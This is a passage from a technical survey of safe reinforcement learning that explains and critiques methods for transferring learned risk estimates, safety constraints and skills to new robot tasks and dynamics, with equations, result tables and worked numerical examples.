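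The experiments compared SQRL with plain SAC and four earlier safe methods. The first optimised the predicted worst case instead of the average return, the second used an ensemble of ten networks to estimate the return cautiously, and the third was constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The fourth followed Geibel and Wysotzki in subtracting estimated risk from the objective, and it reused SQRL's pretrained policy and critic. All the methods went through the same two phases.

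On the lava map, every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL did so safely, falling about 1% of the time during learning. The Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. In the hand task, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC turned it more successfully.

The Minitaur result is the best evidence for transfer. SAC also started from a policy trained to walk at the lower speed, so SQRL's advantage must come from the critic and how the agent uses it. But the comparison doesn't include a critic trained from scratch on the target task, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the earlier task.

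A rate of 5% also still means many falls. Fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps, or at least 1,000 episodes. If the rate is per episode, the robot fell at least 50 times while learning to walk a third faster. That would be better than 150 falls, but few laboratories would accept it for an expensive machine. These counts exclude falls during pretraining.

Even with its safety policy, SQRL learned faster and more steadily than SAC on the target tasks, except for the cube task. SAC's performance sometimes dropped sharply, mainly because it tried new behaviour that ended the episode early, and SQRL avoided many of these setbacks. On the cube task, Srinivasan and colleagues describe the safety policy as overly cautious, which would make sense if turning the cube further requires finger movements that looked dangerous or were rare during practice.

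They also varied the dynamics of the Minitaur's environment. One target task had 25% more foot friction, and another had randomised friction and randomised body and leg masses. They report that SQRL could still learn safely. These are modest changes to one robot, and SQRL does not adjust the critic to them.

### Giving the policy a forecast of danger

If a transferred critic is used to restrict which actions the agent may take, each overestimate of risk removes an option. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) instead give the policy the risk information as an extra input, and the policy learns how to use it. Their method, SRPL, can be added to any reinforcement learning algorithm.

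Excessive caution can itself be a problem. An agent that has costly accidents early in training may come to treat every state as dangerous and stop exploring. In one small grid world, an agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water. An ordinary agent learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near the start, which kept it safe but didn't get it across. An agent that also received the distance to the nearest water cell as input explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

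Most environments don't supply such a distance, so SRPL learns a substitute called the steps-to-cost model. This network takes a state and outputs a probability for each number of steps until the next unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon $H$. The last category also covers the case where the agent reaches no unsafe state within the horizon.

The training labels come from the agent's own episodes. After each episode, the algorithm goes back through the states and records for each one how many steps later the agent entered an unsafe state. Write $\delta$ for that number, or $H$ if the episode contained no violation, and $p_t(s)$ for the predicted probability of $t$ steps. The network then minimises

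$$-\log p_{\delta}(s),$$

which rewards it for giving a high probability to what actually happened. The policy receives the state together with the whole list of probabilities.

This list contains more information than a risk measure. You can compute a discounted risk from the list as $\sum_{t<H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{t}\, p_t(s)$, but you can't recover the list from the risk. With a risk discount of 0.8, a certain collision in ten steps and a 13% chance of a collision at the next step both give a risk of about 0.11. A policy that receives only this number can't distinguish the two cases, even though the first calls for a turn at some point in the next few steps and the second for immediate action.

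The model trains on the agent's recent episodes, which come from many versions of its policy. Mani and colleagues want the model to describe the state rather than the behaviour of one policy, because they expect that to transfer better. They discard the oldest episodes because those would make the forecasts irrelevant to what the agent does now. The forecasts therefore still depend on the agent's behaviour, averaged over many versions of the policy.

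In tests of alternatives with CPO as the base algorithm, adding the current policy's expected risk as a single number did not help, probably because CPO already estimates future cost. A distribution learned only from the current policy's episodes helped, but less than one learned from the longer history.

### From pressing buttons to reaching goals

For the transfer test, Mani and colleagues used two Safety Gym tasks with the same simple robot. In the source task, PointButton1, the robot has to press the right buttons while avoiding hazardous areas and moving objects, and pressing a wrong button incurs a cost. In the target task, PointGoal1, the robot has to reach a randomly placed goal without entering hazardous areas. Both tasks had a cost limit of 10 per episode.

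The original versions of these tasks have inputs of different sizes, because each kind of object has its own set of distance readings. Mani and colleagues merged these into one set that gives the distance to the nearest object in each direction and that object's type. Without this change, a network trained on one task couldn't take the other task's state as input. The steps-to-cost model covered the next 80 steps, in groups of four.

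Results without any transfer, including the cost rate per step, provide a point of comparison.

| Method, trained from scratch | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost rate | PointButton1 return | PointButton1 cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 | 0.0161 | 0.91 | 0.0164 |
| CPO with SRPL | 11.63 | 0.0149 | 2.21 | 0.0153 |

On PointGoal1, the extra input raised the return by 86% and lowered the cost rate by about 7%, so it mainly improved task performance.

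Mani and colleagues report the transfer results as learning curves. In one set of runs, they transferred only the steps-to-cost model from PointButton1 and trained the policy from scratch. With the model frozen, the agent learned PointGoal1 faster than plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner, but its final performance was worse than with a model trained on PointGoal1 from the start. They attribute this to the different distribution of costly states in the two tasks. When they let the transferred model continue to train on PointGoal1, final performance was about the same as with a model trained from scratch, and the agent still met the cost limit sooner.

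In the other set, the policy also came from PointButton1, which alone made CPO learn faster. Adding the frozen model sped up learning considerably more, and fine-tuning the model further improved both speed and safety. The frozen model also helped when the target task had a different cost limit from the source task, which makes sense because the model predicts when a cost will occur, not how much cost is acceptable.

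This suggests that risk knowledge from an earlier task is most useful at the start of a new one, and that the agent should be free to correct it afterwards. SQRL doesn't allow this because its critic is fixed. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of tasks, with transfer tested in one direction. PointButton1 has more kinds of danger than PointGoal1, including moving objects, so a model trained only on PointGoal1's stationary hazards might do much worse on PointButton1.

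SRPL also gives up some protection, because nothing prevents the policy from driving on when the model predicts a likely collision in two steps. Mani and colleagues also point out that the model is poor at detecting danger far ahead. It rates the start of a long one-way track as safe, even when the track ends in an unsafe state that the agent can no longer avoid.

### Learning the shared constraint from demonstrations

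SQRL and SRPL both need labels for unsafe states, which are difficult to provide for some rules. For example, most drivers keep a sensible distance from the car in front, but few could say exactly how close is too close. An algorithm can try to infer such a rule from demonstrations by people who follow it.

Demonstrations of a single task leave the safety rule ambiguous. If a kitchen robot always passes to the left of the table in the demonstrations, the right side may be forbidden or just a longer route. An algorithm that treats everything the expert avoided as unsafe will be far too cautious on the next task. Demonstrations with other destinations can resolve this ambiguity, because an expert will eventually have a reason to pass on the right. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks this way and derives conditions under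 which the learned constraint keeps an agent safe on an unseen task. Those conditions don't account for errors caused by having a limited number of demonstrations.

Yoo and Seo (2025), in *DIAL*, add an estimate of how uncertain the constraint is. Their method alternates between two steps. In one, a policy learns to do the tasks within the current version of the constraint. In the other, the constraint changes so that it separates the policy's behaviour from the experts'. If $\zeta(\tau)$ is the estimated probability that a whole path $\tau$ is safe, the standard update follows

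$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{experts}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\omega(\tau)\,\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big].$$

The first term makes the experts' paths look safer, and the second makes the policy's paths look less safe. The weight $\omega$ corrects for training the policy under a slightly older constraint. Where the policy takes a shortcut that no expert took, only the second term applies, so the shortcut looks less safe. Once the policy behaves like the experts, the two terms cancel.

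DIAL replaces the single number $\zeta$ with a Beta distribution over values between 0 and 1. It then takes the distribution's CVaR, which here is the average over the most pessimistic fraction $\lambda$ of the estimates. Suppose the distribution for some path has density $2\zeta$, so that high values are more likely than low ones. CVaR is the ordinary mean, 0.67, at $\lambda = 1$ and falls to 0.33 at $\lambda = 0.25$. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore doubles the estimated chance of being unsafe from 0.33 to 0.67, without any new data. The same change would make little difference for a path whose distribution is narrow, so a low $\lambda$ makes the agent avoid paths whose safety the demonstrations leave uncertain.

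During the first stage, training uses random values of $\lambda$, and the policy earns a bonus for visiting as wide a range of states as the constraint allows. The constraint then has more behaviour to learn from, and the next task starts with a policy that can already move around safely. On the new task, the constraint stays fixed and only the policy trains. Yoo and Seo choose $\lambda$ for that task by trying several values (a grid search). They recommend a low value if the experts stayed near the limit of what is safe, and a high one if they kept well away from it.

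In four simulated tasks, the agent received a new reward with the same safety requirements. DIAL was compared with MERL, which learns a reward from each task's demonstrations and averages those rewards, and MECL, which does the same with constraints. The table gives the finished policy's return and cost, separated by a slash.

| Task | Cost limit | MERL | MECL | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.5 | 74.2 / 4.26 | 36.2 / 0.64 | 92.9 / 0.41 |
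| CartPole | 5 | 695 / 99.4 | 694 / 86.1 | 693 / 3.66 |
| BasicNav | 10 | 215 / 98.7 | 210 / 74.7 | 213 / 4.32 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 13.3 / 34.3 | 7.08 / 27.5 | 10.55 / 20.3 |

Only DIAL stayed within the limit, and it did so on all four tasks. On CartPole and BasicNav, staying within the limit barely reduced its reward. On PointGoal, where objects appear in random places, its return was about 21% lower than MERL's.

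Yoo and Seo also used a simulated road junction. The demonstrations showed left and right turns, and the agent then had to reach a new destination through more aggressive traffic. It succeeded in about 80% of episodes, and Yoo and Seo attribute the rest to timeouts when the surrounding traffic jammed or crashed. But they had told the algorithm to look at speed, distance to the car ahead, collisions and leaving the road, so it only had to infer how often each could happen. COCL, an earlier method that also infers a shared constraint, did slightly better than DIAL with few demonstrations, but DIAL overtook it as the number grew.

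The costs in the table exclude violations during training. The policy has to act in the environment while the constraint is still forming, and each additional value of $\lambda$ tried requires more training on the new task. DIAL removes the need to label accidents, but it has not been shown to prevent them while the agent learns.

### When the new task has different unsafe states

All three methods assume that what was unsafe before is unsafe now. SRPL's test did not fully meet this assumption, since PointButton1 has wrong buttons to avoid and PointGoal1 does not. If the rules change, a risk measure that was accurate for the old task can be wrong for the new one. For example, a warehouse might close an aisle without changing the robot or the floor.

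*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies this opposite case, in which the tasks share their dynamics and reward but differ in what counts as unsafe. In one of its environments, a four-legged robot must walk in the same direction in every task, but the safe path winds differently each time, so the robot can't find it just by being more cautious about falling. A single policy trained on all the tasks had an average cost of 5.13 times the limit over six environments.

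Guan and colleagues' method, COSTA, has to infer which rules apply. A network condenses a set of recorded steps, each with its cost, into a short description of the task, which the policy and the critic take as an extra input. Each task's data come from a policy that followed that task's rules, so the network can identify the task from where the robot walked and ignore the costs. This fails when a new robot walks somewhere else. To prevent it, Guan and colleagues copy the recorded steps and replace their costs with the costs they would have had in another task. The network must then give the two versions different descriptions, which it can do only by using the costs.

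FOCAL, an earlier method without this relabelling, had an average cost of 0.65 times the limit when it identified the task from recorded data, but 3.86 times the limit when it had to identify the task from data it collected by acting. When Guan and colleagues gave it the correct task, the cost fell to 0.53 times the limit, so the excess came from misidentifying the task rather than from the policy. COSTA's average cost was 0.43 times the limit with recorded data and 0.45 times with data it collected itself.

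On a new task, COSTA's agent tries the behaviour that suited each earlier task. It ends an attempt once the cost exceeds the limit by a set margin, and keeps the attempts that earned the most reward within the limit. The agent therefore learns where the unsafe areas are partly by entering them, which is acceptable if a robot only strays from a marked path, but not if it has to break objects to learn which ones are fragile.

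## Can risk be learned for whole skills?

In Recovery RL's maze, even an accurate critic could predict an inevitable collision at most two steps ahead, which may be too late to turn away. Engineers could instead estimate the risk of a whole skill, such as reaching into a box, before the agent starts it. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) and *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) both use offline data to learn safer skills, though they use "skill" in different senses.

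### Skills as latent variables

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) defines a skill as a fixed number $H$ of consecutive actions. With $H = 10$, a skill for a seven-joint arm contains 70 numbers, which is a lot for a policy to choose at once. The method therefore trains a network to compress each sequence into a latent variable $z$, a short list of numbers that doesn't appear in the data.

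Their model has three networks. An encoder turns a recorded action sequence into $z$, a decoder turns $z$ back into actions, and a skill prior predicts which skills are likely in the current state. The encoder and decoder train by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(a_{t:t+H-1}\,|\,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\,|\,a_{t:t+H-1})\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over $z$, $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far two distributions differ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to the normal distribution, so that a random $z$ also decodes to a plausible movement.

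On a new task, a high-level policy picks $z$, and the agent executes all $H$ decoded actions before the policy picks again. A penalty keeps the policy close to the skill prior, so a robot holding a kettle mostly tries to lift it rather than sweep with it. The policy trains on the new task's reward, but the skills and the prior come from recordings without reward or safety labels. The prior therefore does not discourage dangerous skills that were common in the data.

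### Why judge a whole sequence?

In the corridor example, with the robot two steps from a wall, the risk of the first step forward depended on whether the robot then drove on or turned back. The skill "drive forward twice" fixes both actions, so it ends in a collision whatever the policy usually does. Such a short horizon also needs no discount, so a ten-step skill that is certain to end in a collision can have a risk of 1.

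However, the estimate covers only what happens during the skill. A skill that leaves the robot at full speed just in front of the wall counts as safe if the collision comes one step after the skill ends.

The most direct comparison with single-step checks comes from Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. They use options, which are skills with their own policy and stopping rule, so an option can react to what happens while it runs. The probability that option $o$ finishes safely from state $s$ is

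$$P(\text{safe}\,|\,s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}\,|\,s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\,|\,s',o)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that the option stops in the next state. The first factor is the safety of one action, which comes from hand-written rules. If the option stops, nothing more can go wrong under it. If it continues, the formula multiplies by the safety of the rest. A critic learns this from single transitions, and the agent then picks each option with a probability proportional to its estimated safety and the policy's own preference.

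In one test, an agent had to cross a small simulated city without driving into pedestrians. At each step it had a 30% chance of being forced to repeat its previous move, so it could not always stop or turn in time. Compared with judging single actions, judging whole options cut violations by 75% when the critic learned online and by 98% when the critic had trained beforehand. Both kinds of agent learned a nearly optimal route. Part of the gain may come from the options themselves, which take the agent from one intersection to the next. But the online version also had 80% fewer violations than an agent that used the same options with a Lagrangian penalty, so the safety estimate must have helped too. Ascari and colleagues supplied the options and the safety rules by hand and assumed perfect sensors.

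### What is lost without interruption

A fixed action sequence can't react to what happens, and this also distorts what an algorithm learns from a log. Suppose a person steers the robot down a corridor many times. In half the runs, somebody steps out of a doorway and the driver brakes. In the rest, nobody appears and the driver keeps driving. The sequence "keep driving" occurs only in runs with an empty corridor, so its recorded risk is 0, even though a robot that commits to it without looking will hit somebody half the time.

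*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) analyses the same problem for rewards. A critic that evaluates action sequences cannot distinguish a lucky success from a reliable one unless replaying the recorded actions blindly leads to roughly the same states as in the data. The paper proves that even if this holds on average, the learned policy can lose almost half of the maximum possible return, because it may choose exactly the sequences whose recorded results were lucky. An agent that minimises estimated risk would have the same weakness.

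Committing to a sequence of actions also has a drawback during execution, because the later actions rely on increasingly outdated information about the state (*DREAM-Chunk*, 2026). *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that committing to long action sequences is largely a feature of imitation learning, and that the best robot policies in reinforcement learning replan as often as possible.

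The critic can evaluate a longer sequence of actions than the agent executes. Li, Park and Levine train a critic on long sequences, but their policy outputs only the beginning of one. *SEAR* (2026) trains an agent that executes a random portion of each sequence before it replans. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) applies a related idea to safety. Its critic predicts whether the system will stay safe for $H$ steps, and a filter uses this prediction to correct one action at a time.

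### SAFER: contrasting safe and unsafe actions

SAFER's skills don't have the problem of interruption, because each $z$ decodes to a single action and the policy picks a new $z$ at every time step. They share only the latent variable with the skills above. The method therefore changes which actions the policy can easily reach, so that most of them are safe, instead of estimating the risk of a sequence.

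Slack and colleagues started from a weakness in PARROT, an earlier method that learns useful actions from recordings. If PARROT trains only on safe, successful behaviour, it never learns what to avoid. Networks of this type can also assign a high likelihood to data unlike anything they trained on, and PARROT gave high likelihoods to unsafe actions when tested on recordings held out from training.

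SAFER trains on failures as well. Its data come from many tasks, and each recorded state-action pair has labels for whether it violated a safety constraint and whether the attempt succeeded. A network uses the last 16 states to infer a safety variable $c$, which is meant to capture whatever determines safety in the current situation. Earlier states help because, for example, a past camera image may show an obstacle that the arm now hides.

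A second network, a normalising flow, converts $z$, the state and $c$ into an action. A flow is invertible, so the algorithm can calculate exactly how likely any given action is. Both networks train together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}}\,|\,s,c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\,|\,s,c)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c\,|\,\text{recent states})\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

The first term makes recorded safe actions more likely and the second makes unsafe ones less likely, so $c$ must carry information that distinguishes them. The second term has no upper limit, because a likelihood can always get closer to zero. To keep training stable, Slack and colleagues limited the size of the gradients and froze the second term if it began to diverge.

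On a new task, both networks stay fixed. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC, trains only the policy that picks $z$, using the task's reward and no safety labels. Slack and colleagues also restrict every component of $z$ to a range from $-\eta$ to $\eta$, because values near zero should correspond to the safest actions. They chose $\eta$ so that at most 15% of the recorded actions inside the range were unsafe.

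### How SAFER did at grasping

The tests imitate the game Operation. A simulated robot arm has to lift an object out of a box without touching the box, and it sees only a 48-by-48-pixel camera image. Slack and colleagues built 40 such tasks with different boxes and objects, collected data with a noisy scripted controller, and tested their method on six of the harder tasks. They don't make clear whether the training data included those six.

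The table shows success rates and the number of steps with a violation during 50,000 steps of learning.

| Task | SAFER success | PARROT success | SAFER violations | PARROT violations | SAC violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 0.0% | 610 | 6,332 | 2,045 |
| 2 | 87.4% | 12.8% | 51 | 307 | 876 |
| 3 | 89.3% | 25.7% | 10 | 13 | 1,055 |
| 4 | 28.1% | 16.1% | 455 | 541 | 2,736 |
| 5 | 54.4% | 33.9% | 1,707 | 2,414 | 2,188 |
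| 6 | 83.3% | 6.3% | 7 | 932 | 756 |

SAFER had the highest success rate on every task, and 73% fewer violations than PARROT in total. On tasks 3 and 4, though, the difference in violations was much smaller than the variation between runs. SAC without learned skills almost never succeeded.

Both new parts of the method were necessary. When Slack and colleagues removed only the contrast, violations over the six tasks rose from 2,840 to 18,481, more than for SAC. They tested removing only the safety variable on two tasks, and success never exceeded 10% on either.

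The comparison included no method with a safety critic. Slack and colleagues left out methods that need a constraint function during online learning, because their setting doesn't provide one. The results therefore show that unsafe examples improve learned skills, but not that SAFER is safer than Recovery RL.

### What SAFER's theorem assumes

Slack and colleagues also claim that there is a range $(-\eta, \eta)$ in which every $z$ produces a safe action in every state, so any policy restricted to that range would be safe. They assume that every state has at least one safe action, and that training has made every safe action far more likely than every unsafe one.

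The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which is that the network already separates safe from unsafe actions perfectly, even in states it was not trained on. The proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. It treats likely actions as those with $z$ near zero, but an action's likelihood also depends on how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around it.

The first assumption can also fail, since a robot moving too fast to brake may have no safe action left. The theorem gives no method for finding $\eta$ from limited data, and Slack and colleagues deliberately allowed some unsafe actions in their experiments. They did check their settings by sampling random actions on the test tasks, and report that the share of unsafe actions generally stayed within the chosen limit.

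### SSkP: learning from incomplete labels

Zhang and Guo's Safe Skill Planning (SSkP) evaluates sequences of actions. It uses the skill model of Pertsch and colleagues, with ten actions per skill, and adds a predictor $P(c=1\,|\,s,z)$ that estimates how likely skill $z$ is to lead to a violation if the agent starts it in state $s$.

The predictor learns from demonstrations. A pair of state and skill is a positive (unsafe) example if a violation follows within ten steps. Zhang and Guo leave all other pairs unlabelled rather than count them as safe, because a robot that wobbled badly but happened to stay upright was not safe.

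This is positive-unlabelled learning, in which an algorithm has some confirmed positive examples and many unlabelled ones that may be positive or negative. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) compare it to medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes.

Write $L^1(D)$ for the average loss if every example in $D$ should be positive, and $L^0(D)$ for the average loss if every example should be negative. SSkP minimises

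$$\lambda L^1(D^p) + \max\big\{0,\; L^0(D^u) - \lambda L^0(D^p)\big\},$$

where $D^p$ contains the positive examples, $D^u$ contains the unlabelled ones, and $\lambda$ now stands for the estimated share of positives among the unlabelled examples.

The subtraction corrects for unsafe pairs hidden in the unlabelled data. Suppose 20% of the unlabelled pairs are unsafe, and the predictor correctly gives these a risk of 0.9 and the safe ones 0.1. With the logarithmic loss $-\log(1-P)$, treating all unlabelled pairs as safe gives an average loss of 0.545. The unsafe pairs contribute 0.461 of this, even though the predictor rated them correctly. The labelled unsafe pairs provide an estimate of that contribution, $0.2 \times 2.303 = 0.461$. Subtracting it leaves 0.084, the loss from the safe pairs.

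When the network is flexible and there are few positive examples, the difference can become negative, which a real loss can't. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) showed that such networks then overfit badly, and introduced taking the maximum of the difference and zero to prevent this.

The correction is accurate only if the labelled positives resemble the hidden ones, and in SSkP they probably don't. The labelled examples come from the last ten steps before a fall, when the danger is most obvious, while the hidden ones include early mistakes and near misses. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, warned that this kind of bias is common and found that accounting for it improved the trained classifiers. SSkP does not account for it. If the predictor gave the hidden unsafe pairs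 in the example above a risk of only 0.3, their penalty would be 0.071, but the formula would still subtract 0.461.

The examples have a second problem. An episode ends at a violation, so the last states before it have fewer than ten recorded actions left, too few to encode as a skill. Zhang and Guo therefore pair each recorded state with a skill sampled from the prior. The robot may never have executed that skill, and because the prior depends only on the state, the sample carries no information about whether an accident followed. In principle, the predictor can therefore learn from the offline data which states are dangerous, but not which skill is safest in a given state. It has to learn that online, from the skills the agent executes.

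### Risk planning during online learning

Before executing each skill, the agent searches for a safer alternative to what its policy proposes. It samples 512 skills from the policy and fits a normal distribution to them. It then samples 512 skills from that distribution, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and fits a new distribution to those. After six rounds, it draws one skill from the final distribution, decodes it into ten actions and executes them, stopping early only if a violation occurs. The outcome provides new examples for the risk predictor.

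Recovery RL's planner works in a similar way but needs a model of the dynamics to predict each later state. SSkP doesn't need one because its predictor evaluates the whole skill at once. However, SSkP has no risk threshold, so it searches for a less risky skill even when the policy's proposal was already safe enough, and the search ignores reward.

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated robots that had to move without falling over or hitting their heads on the ground. They compared it with Recovery RL, CPQ, and SMBPO, which learns a model of the dynamics and penalises predicted paths that lead to unsafe states. Each method learned online for a million steps, in three runs. The table gives the average reward per step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000.

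| Robot | SSkP | Recovery RL | SMBPO | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 | 13.12 | 28.68 | 11.80 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 | 146.30 | 147.00 | 92.25 |
| Hopper | 8.86 | 7.10 | 5.74 | 6.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

SSkP came first on three robots, but its lead on Humanoid is negligible given only three runs. SMBPO came first on Ant even though it failed to learn a good policy there, which is the usual weakness of such ratios. The separate curves for reward and violations are more informative. On Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, SSkP had about as many violations as the next best method, excluding CPQ, which had few violations but learned very little. Much of SSkP's advantage on those robots therefore came from higher reward rather than fewer violations.

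In further tests on Ant and Hopper, results got worse when the agent took the least risky skill from a single batch, and worse still without the risk predictor, so the skill model alone does not explain the gain. Zhang and Guo show that predicted risk falls with each round of planning, which confirms that the search works but not that the chosen skills are actually safer.

### Labels, transfer and remaining failures

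SAFER needs far more labels than SSkP before the agent starts, because every recorded action must have a safety label. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a large, well-labelled dataset with enough unsafe examples may be hard to get. But the agent can then learn a new task without a collision detector. SSkP only requires a record of when accidents happened in the demonstrations, but it must also detect every violation during online learning.

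Only SAFER was designed for transfer to new tasks, and its tests varied the box and the object but not the arm. Zhang and Guo report no test in which the agent learned a new task using skills or a predictor trained on a different task.

The two methods also fail in different ways. SAFER's networks stay fixed on the new task and the reward doesn't penalise touching the box, so if the networks wrongly make an unsafe action likely, nothing directly discourages the policy from repeating it. On task 5, SAFER still touched the box in 1,707 of 50,000 steps. SSkP can correct such errors only after they have caused accidents, and it can't abandon a skill halfway when the robot starts to tip.

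Neither paper tests its method under changed dynamics, which could be a particular problem for SSkP. Its decoder turns a given $z$ into the same ten commands in every state, so on a robot with a weaker motor those commands could lead to quite different states than they did in the demonstrations.

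## How does meta-learning adapt a risk measure to changed dynamics?

A robot with a weakened motor can fall while making movements that used to be safe. Falls are still unsafe, but the risk measure the robot learned before the fault no longer predicts them correctly. Luo and colleagues designed MESA ("meta-learning for safe adaptation") for this case. It trains its risk measure, a safety critic, on logs from several environments with different dynamics, so that a small dataset from the damaged robot should be enough to correct the critic.

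### The same falls from different actions

In MESA, all environments share the same states, actions and violation labels and differ only in their dynamics. For example, a running robot violates the constraint whenever its head hits the floor, regardless of which motors work. But a hard push with the hind leg may be harmless when the front leg can catch the robot's weight and cause a fall when the front motor has failed.

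The robot's observations don't directly show which motor has failed. They might contain the position and speed of each joint, and these can be identical on a healthy and a damaged robot at the moment the push begins. The critic then gets the same input in both cases, even though the correct risk differs.

Pooling logs from different robots can hide a risk that is high on only one of them. Suppose engineers have equally large logs from four robots, and a certain push has a risk of 0 on three of them and 0.36 on the fourth. A critic that minimises the squared error on the pooled data learns the average, 0.09. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the agent may make this push on every robot, including the fourth, where the risk of a fall is well above the threshold.

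MESA starts with two kinds of offline data:

- a dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ from each of several source environments, with examples of violations
- a dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{target}}$ from the target environment, which is 10 to 100 times smaller than each source dataset.

Each transition needs a violation label but no reward, so the source logs can come from robots doing other tasks. The agent never acts in the source environments and acts in the target environment only in the last of MESA's three phases.

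### Training a network to be easy to fine-tune

MESA's first phase uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that works with any model trained by gradient descent. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced it to let a model learn a new task from very few examples. Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that already do well on average over the training tasks. MAML looks for weights that do well after brief fine-tuning on each task:

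$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

Training has two nested loops. The inner loop takes a gradient step on each task separately, from the same starting weights $\theta$. The outer loop measures each task's loss after its step, using fresh examples from that task, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the sum. The starting weights therefore score well only if fine-tuning on some of a task's examples improves the results on others.

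The outer loop computes how a change in the starting weights affects the loss after the inner step, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version that omits them. On an image benchmark with five examples per class, this version reached 63.15% accuracy, compared with 63.11% for the full method, and sped up the network computation by about a third.

In the simplest test of MAML, each task was to fit a sine wave of unknown height and shift from a few points. A network with ordinary pretraining adapted badly to five points, because the waves it was trained on often had different outputs for the same input. A critic trained on pooled logs has the same problem. The MAML network recovered the wave even in the half of the range where it had no points, so it had learned something about the shape all the waves share.

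### A worked example

A toy example has a critic with a single weight $\psi$ and two source environments. The critic's loss is $\psi^2$ in environment A and $4(\psi-1)^2$ in environment B, so the best weight is 0 in A and 1 in B. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. The derivative of the sum, $10\psi - 8$, is zero at $\psi = 0.8$, which is closer to B's best weight because the same error adds four times as much loss there.

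Now suppose the critic may take one gradient step of size 0.1 in whichever environment it ends up in. In A, the gradient is $2\psi$, so the step changes the weight to $0.8\psi$. In B, the gradient is $8(\psi-1)$, so the distance from the best weight shrinks from $\psi-1$ to $0.2(\psi-1)$. MAML minimises the summed loss after these steps,

$$(0.8\psi)^2 + 4\big(0.2(\psi-1)\big)^2 = 0.64\psi^2 + 0.16(\psi-1)^2,$$

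and its derivative, $1.6\psi - 0.32$, is zero at $\psi = 0.2$.

| Starting weight | Summed loss before the step | Loss in A after it | Loss in B after it | Summed loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (joint training) | 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.006 | 0.416 |
| 0.2 (MAML) | 2.6 | 0.026 | 0.102 | 0.128 |

Before the step, the summed loss at MAML's starting point is 3.25 times that at the joint starting point. After the step, MAML's loss is lower than the joint one's by the same factor. One step covers four fifths of the distance to the best weight in B, but only a fifth in A. MAML therefore starts near the best weight for A, because learning is slower there, and uses fine-tuning to adapt to B. The first-order version would settle on a starting weight of 0.5, with a summed loss of 0.2 after the step.

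The numbers are also a reason not to let a meta-learned critic control a robot before it has adapted, because a critic trained on pooled data may well be more accurate until then.

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, call a task hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it, as it does in A. For linear regression, they prove that MAML has a large advantage over joint training only if some tasks are considerably harder than others and the best weights for the hard tasks are close together but far from those for the easy tasks. If the losses in the example were $\psi^2$ and $(\psi-1)^2$, both methods would start at 0.5 and MAML would gain nothing.

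Collins and colleagues found the same pattern in a test on handwritten characters, where the hard tasks involved distinguishing characters from the same alphabet. On new hard tasks, MAML reached 95.4% accuracy when the hard tasks were similar to one another and 81.2% when they varied more. Joint training stayed below 50% in both cases.

This suggests that MAML helps a safety critic most when the faults that are slow to learn resemble each other. However, the proof does not cover safety critics, because their training targets change as they learn.

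The example also allows only one gradient step, whereas MESA's critic usually takes 500 on the target data. After ten steps, the summed loss would be about 0.007 from the joint starting point and 0.0005 from MAML's, so the difference would hardly matter. If MAML still helps after 500 steps, the reason is probably that the target dataset is small. A large network can fit a few hundred transitions in many ways, and its starting weights influence which fit it finds. This explanation is consistent with the sine-wave test, in which Finn and colleagues' network was trained to do well after one step but kept improving with more steps and did not overfit.

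### MESA's three phases

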